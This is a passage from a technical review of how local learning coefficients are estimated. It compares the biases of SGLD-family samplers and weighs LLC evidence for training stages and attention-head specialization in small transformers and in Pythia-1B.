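| SGLD | Underestimates, with high variance | Accurate, close to SGHMC and SGNHT |
| RMSPropSGLD | Mild overestimation at most | Systematically overestimates |
| AdamSGLD | Mild overestimation at most | Systematically overestimates |
| SGHMC | Accurate, but less precise | Accurate and more precise |
| SGNHT | Accurate, but less precise | Accurate and more precise |

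SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall. When Hitchcock and Hoogland raised SGLD's step size to correct its underestimates at special parameters, they mostly got more numerical failures. SGLD's underestimates in the two-weight networks of *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* fit the same pattern. The two adaptive samplers, which did best in the larger networks, overestimated at generic parameters. Their estimates varied less there than at special parameters, so the error is a consistent bias rather than noise. (Hitchcock and Hoogland's discussion describes the bias as apparently absent at special parameters, while their figure captions mention mild overestimation there too.)

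They have no explanation for the overestimation. Errors may cancel at special parameters, as in the example with steep and gentle directions. Special parameters have many degenerate directions that a chain explores too slowly, and the resulting underestimate could offset an overestimate in the steep directions. Generic parameters have fewer slow directions, so the overestimate would remain. But then a smaller step size should have worked better at generic parameters, and separate tuning did not select one. This explanation can hold only if the step sizes tried were far apart.

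The bias may also come from omitting a correction term in the original theory of RMSPropSGLD. A chain whose step size depends on its position spends too much time where the steps are small, which is where the gradients are large. The correction term cancels this effect, but Li and colleagues recommend leaving it out to save time, and Hitchcock and Hoogland's pseudocode does not include it. Without the term, a quadratic direction would contribute 1 to the estimated LLC instead of 1/2 if the step size responded instantly to the gradient (author's calculation). With b = 0.99 the response is slow, and Li and colleagues prove that the extra error is then small, but their proof assumes bounded gradients, which DLNs do not have. The missing term also doesn't explain why the bias is mostly absent at special parameters. Running the small networks again with the correction term and a finer grid of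 step sizes would take little compute and would test both explanations.

The printed pseudocode for SGHMC and SGNHT multiplies the gradient by ε/2 but gives the noise a variance of 2αε. With small steps, this samples at half the intended inverse temperature, so a fully converged chain would return twice the true LLC (author's calculation). Multiplying the gradient by ε instead would fix the error. Both samplers gave accurate estimates, which suggests that the experiments used the correct scaling and only the printed pseudocode is wrong. Otherwise, slow exploration must have offset the doubling, and the samplers' accuracy would be partly luck.

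Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend RMSPropSGLD, which is still the most reasonable default for large networks because it did well at special parameters in networks of size 1M and up and is the easiest of the five to tune. But the recommendation relies on results at the most degenerate solutions, and training may not end at one. No one has compared the samplers at generic parameters in large networks, so RMSPropSGLD's overestimation there could shrink with size, as the advantage of SGHMC and SGNHT at special parameters did, or it could persist. An absolute LLC from RMSPropSGLD may therefore well be too high, and a second estimate from SGHMC or SGNHT would be a sensible check.

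The bias also affects comparisons between solutions, because it depends on how degenerate each solution is. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD are roughly right at special parameters and too high at generic ones, while SGLD is too low at special parameters and roughly right at generic ones. If the same pattern holds within a single network, all three samplers' estimates would correctly rise when the network moves from a more degenerate solution to a less degenerate one, but they would rise too much.

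## What the estimates show in networks with no known value

The best-known results based on LLC estimates concern small transformers, the type of network used in language models. No one knows the exact LLC of these networks, so confidence in the results depends on how stable the estimates are and whether other evidence is consistent with them.

### Training stages and attention heads

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a transformer with about 3 million parameters on text. The model had two layers of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens (words or parts of words) to later ones. The researchers estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout training, smoothed the curve and placed a stage boundary wherever it levelled off, which divided training into five stages.

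| Stage | Last step | Change in test loss | Change in LLC estimate | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common phrases, and the use of position |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences |
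| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing significant found |

The last column comes from separate measurements of the network's behavior and attention patterns. For example, the network's predictions were closest to two-token statistics around the end of LM1.

Hoogland and colleagues made the estimates with plain SGLD, running 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint. They reset the random seed each time, so every checkpoint received the same noise and batches, which makes the curve smoother. When they tested different seeds, the curve kept its shape but was noisier.

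The two large rises are much larger than any plausible noise, but the smallest changes are harder to judge. For a second transformer, trained on a regression task, Hoogland and colleagues report that estimates with different seeds had a standard deviation of 4.2, while the estimate changes by only 3.56 in that network's last stage. For the language model, they describe the noise late in training as high and draw no conclusions from possible subdivisions of LM5. The dip of 1.57 in LM3 is better supported than its size suggests, because all five training runs with different seeds showed stages LM1 to LM4.

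Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, studied the same kind of network one head at a time. They let SGLD change only the weights of a single head, which gives each head its own LLC. They automatically clustered the heads by their LLC curves over training, and the clusters matched types of head they had identified in other ways. In the second layer, heads with low LLCs followed simple rules, such as closing a bracket, while heads with high LLCs had memorized many common phrases.

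Wang and colleagues also replaced the training text with computer code. Two induction heads with almost the same LLC on ordinary text had clearly different LLCs on code, so they predicted that the head with the higher value specialized in patterns common in code. They then removed each head in turn and looked at which predictions worsened most. The examples for the head with the higher LLC did contain more punctuation and special characters.

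Wang and colleagues write that they cannot guarantee the values are accurate, but have reason to believe that the order of the heads is correct. The benchmark is little direct evidence for this, since its ranking test compares networks of different sizes rather than parts of one network.

### A check on a four-layer transformer

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested two of their samplers, SGLD and RMSPropSGLD, on a language model. They trained a four-layer attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer and estimated the LLCs of individual heads over training, using four step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003. They show the results for one head, the second in the third layer.

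RMSPropSGLD gave similar curves over a wider range of step sizes than SGLD did, and its loss traces had fewer spikes. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD returned no number, whereas SGLD could return a plausible but wrong one. These results match those from deep linear networks.

But this only tests consistency, so a sampler that overestimates by the same amount at every step size would pass. RMSPropSGLD did overestimate consistently at generic parameters. The check is more informative about SGLD, because curves that change with the step size cannot all be right. The stage and head results above both came from SGLD, so it would be worth repeating them with RMSPropSGLD.

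Researchers have since applied the LLC and related methods to much larger networks. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) cites work on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on a reward model with 9 billion. It also notes that nobody had established how far the sampler may move the weights at this scale.

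### Dependence on γ and β

Near a quadratic minimum, the earlier formula for one direction's contribution, summed over all directions, gives

λ̂ = ½ Σ hᵢ / (hᵢ + γ/(nβ)),

where hᵢ is the curvature in direction i. This is half of what David MacKay called the effective number of well-determined parameters. The ratio γ/(nβ) acts as a threshold for which directions count. In a network with a clear gap between steep and flat directions, any threshold inside the gap would give the same answer.

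Ji and colleagues found no such gap in Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters. They computed the curvatures for each of its 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward layers) and evaluated the formula at many thresholds. The estimate never levelled off as the threshold was lowered. Over a wide range, lowering the threshold tenfold made the estimate about four times as large.

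In the 2026 study of grokking, estimates for one trained model changed linearly with the logarithm of γ, which is consistent with this explanation. If the curvatures are spread evenly over many powers of ten, each tenfold reduction in γ brings the same number of new directions above the threshold and raises the estimate by half that number (author's calculation).

Changing the settings can also reverse which of two checkpoints has the higher estimate. Suppose one checkpoint has 100 directions with curvature 1, and another has 300 with curvature 0.001. Their estimates are about 50 and 14 at a threshold of 0.01, but about 50 and 136 at a threshold of 0.0001 (author's calculation). Using the same settings at every checkpoint therefore does not guarantee the right order.

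The thresholds in use vary widely. Hoogland and colleagues set nβ to 21.7, based on their batch size of 100, because the usual choice would have required smaller steps and longer chains. With γ = 100, their threshold is 4.6. If they had used n/log n for the 13 million examples they drew batches from, the threshold would have been about 0.00013 (author's calculation).

### Checkpoints that are not minima

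The LLC is defined at a minimum of the loss, but at a checkpoint taken during training the loss usually still has a slope. The sampler then drifts downhill from the checkpoint, and the average loss of its samples can fall below the reference loss.

Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out the extreme case, a loss that is a pure slope with gradient g and no curvature. Exact sampling then gives a Gaussian centred at a distance nβ‖g‖/γ downhill, and the estimate is

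λ̂ = −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ.

At the settings of Hoogland and colleagues, a gradient of length 0.58 would contribute −1.57 to the estimate, as much as the whole dip in LM3 (author's calculation). Whether the gradient caused the dip depends on how much it changed between the start and end of the stage. But the effect is large enough to matter for the smallest changes in the estimate.

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They report that estimates were stable throughout training when localization was strong enough, but say the reason is still unknown. This stability is only weak evidence that the estimates are reliable, because a pure slope also gives a stable value. Increasing γ doesn't help much once localization is tight, since the contributions of slope and curvature both shrink in proportion to 1/γ. Lowering nβ does help, because the slope term depends on (nβ)² and the curvature term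 only on nβ. Hoogland and colleagues used an unusually low nβ, which gave their estimates some protection against the effect of slope.

An alternative avoids the reference loss altogether. The gamma distribution behind the usual estimator has variance λ/(nβ)², so one can also estimate λ as

λ̂ = (nβ)² Var[L(w)].

Toru Imai proposed this estimator in 2019 and proved that it converges to the right value under the conditions of singular learning theory. In practice, the loss of each sample is computed on random batches, and their noise adds to the variance. Cai's method evaluates the same weights on several batches, estimates the added variance from how much the losses differ, and subtracts it.

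Cai tested it on five small networks trained to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The averages over the five were as follows.

| Estimate | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual estimate, relative to the checkpoint's loss | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Same, relative to the lowest loss on the chain | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Variance, uncorrected | 3,084 | 801 | 559 |
| Variance, corrected for batch noise | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

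The usual estimate was negative on average for the first eight epochs. It then kept rising, while the version with a different reference loss fell. In all five networks, the corrected variance fell to a low point between epochs 37 and 49 and then rose. The uncorrected variance fell between epochs 40 and 100 in every network, because noise made up 77.5% of it at epoch 40 and a smaller share later. So the four methods give different directions of change, and a researcher looking for stages needs to know that direction.

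The noise share depends on the setup. It ranged from 62.5% to 88.2% when Cai varied the strength of localization, and it was measured after averaging over 512 batches per sample. With a single batch, the noise would have been about 1,800 times as large as the corrected value at epoch 40 (author's calculation), so the variance formula needs a correction when it is applied to ordinary batch losses.

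The corrected variance does not isolate the LLC either. A pure slope adds (nβ)²‖g‖²/γ to it, the same amount as before but with a positive sign. When Cai removed the linear part of the loss, the late rise remained in only two of the five networks. The corrected value at epoch 40 also grew 13-fold when the permitted distance from the checkpoint grew 8-fold. Cai therefore presents the method as a diagnostic for a stated scale, not as a measurement of the LLC.

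### How far the samples travel

An LLC estimate is supposed to describe the surroundings of a trained network, so the samples should stay close to that network. In Pythia-1B, the samples moved far away from it. Ji and colleagues ran SGLD on five components and on the whole model, at four checkpoints, using the settings of a standard software library (γ = 100, with nβ at 636 or 1,700). After 160 steps, the typical weight had moved by 3.0 times its own size at a step size of 0.00001, and by 6.9 times at 0.0001.

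These long moves changed the model's predictions, whereas long moves along truly flat directions would have been harmless. Ji and colleagues measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions agree. They allowed at most 0.02 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). The median for the chains was between 1.6 and 3.5 nats, and none of the chains ended within the limits.

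The estimate was also negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases, because the gradient steps trained the model further on the test data. The negative estimates may be less general, because the data consisted of nested brackets and Pythia-1B chose the right closing bracket only 59.5% of the time, so it was far from a minimum on this task. The distance travelled depends much less on the task, since it came almost entirely from the injected noise.

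Stronger localization does not fix the method. To keep weights within 5% of their typical size, γ would have to be about 700,000. At that strength the loss has almost no influence on the chain, which in effect samples only the localizing Gaussian. These samples still show how much random weight changes of a fixed size raise the loss, but for small changes that depends only on the sum of the curvatures, which one can compute without SGLD.

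The stage results raise a similar concern. The LLC estimates in the five language-model runs of Hoogland and colleagues lie roughly between 75 and 150. With nβ = 21.7, an estimate of 100 means that the samples' average loss was 4.6 nats higher than the checkpoint's. Training lowered the test loss by 4.5 nats over all five stages (author's calculation), so moving from the checkpoint to a typical sample raised the loss by about as much as training had lowered it. The estimate still measures how badly perturbations of a certain size damage the network, but it is hard to interpret as a measure of the loss's shape close to the trained weights.

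Ji and colleagues instead kept their samples within the region where predictions hardly change. There the loss was almost exactly quadratic. In their check at a much lower threshold, effects other than curvature typically made up 0.03% of the estimate. This matters because the main argument for using the LLC over simpler measures is that it is sensitive to more than curvature. Hoogland and colleagues support that argument with their regression network, where the estimate kept rising for a while after the sum of the curvatures had begun to fall. But the curvature formula also allows this, because the steepest directions dominate the sum but each adds at most 1/2 to the estimate.

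### Agreement with causal effects

Ji and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether this geometry reflects what the parts of a network do. They first identified 26 components that Pythia-1B uses to match brackets, relying only on interventions such as deleting a component's output. Then they followed all 144 components through 154 checkpoints and compared each one's geometry with the effect of deleting it.

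Changes in the sum of the curvatures between neighbouring checkpoints had a median rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of deletion, after adjusting for loss, weight size and training step. This curvature was computed directly and is not an LLC estimate from SGLD. Most of the correlation reflects a trend across the whole model, because pairing each component's curvature with the median effect of all components gives 0.50. Pairing it with the effect of a randomly chosen other component gives 0.26. A component's own effect fit better than such substitutes for 82% of components, so the curvature contains some information specific to each component, but much less than the correlation of 0.51 suggests.

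The curvature formula at a low threshold, which is closer to a true LLC, was more specific. Its correlation with a component's own effect was 0.40, compared with 0.13 for the model-wide median. But among the 26 components that match brackets, the correlation with a component's own effect was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that these components grew in importance along directions that were already steep, which increases the sum of curvatures but not the number of steep directions.

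They also ran SGLD on every component at every checkpoint, with very weak localization. The estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the gradual development of one internal feature, the distance to the bracket that needs closing, but for changes between neighbouring checkpoints the correlation was 0.02. An estimate like this can follow a slow trend but cannot show when an event happened, which is what dividing training into stages is meant to do.

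Rankings of components at the end of training did better, though they depended on the data and the units. With a sampler that corrects its own errors, the estimated rankings correlated with those from deletion at 0.64 on artificial bracket strings, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. When Ji and colleagues measured distance in raw weights instead of relative to weight size, and changed the scale of the perturbations, the correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56. The true LLC does not depend on the choice of units. All these results come from one model and one main task, so other networks may behave differently.

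### Whether a correct LLC would track circuits

Even with perfect estimates, we would not know whether the LLC changes when, and only when, a network forms a new circuit (a group of parts that together carry out a computation). An informal experiment posted online in 2026 gives reason for doubt. It used a toy model of superposition, a tiny network that must represent several features in two dimensions. The event of interest was a sudden jump in the number of dimensions the network effectively used. Only about a quarter of 20 training runs showed the textbook pattern of a plateau followed by a jump. In those runs, the LLC estimate was higher at the jump than at random points in the same run. But in a setting where no jump occurs, the estimate drifted about three times as much over training as in the standard setting.

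This is one small, informal study, and its LLC values are estimates, so the drift could be a sampler error. It also doesn't directly contradict Hoogland and colleagues, who look for where the curve levels off rather than how much it changes in total. But it does undermine the simpler inference that a changing LLC means a circuit is forming.

Researchers defend the estimates on the grounds that other methods can confirm the findings. Wang and colleagues concede that the estimator has limits but argue that it has repeatedly given a useful signal, and they check their results against deletion experiments and measures based on the Hessian. Such checks are stronger support when the estimate predicts a result than when researchers look for confirmation afterwards. Hoogland and colleagues first found the stage boundaries and then searched for changes in the network that coincided with them. A search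 over many measures will turn up some coincidences by chance, and we can't tell how many to expect without running the same search on randomly placed boundaries. The induction head that specialized in code is better evidence, because the estimate led to a specific prediction that could have failed.
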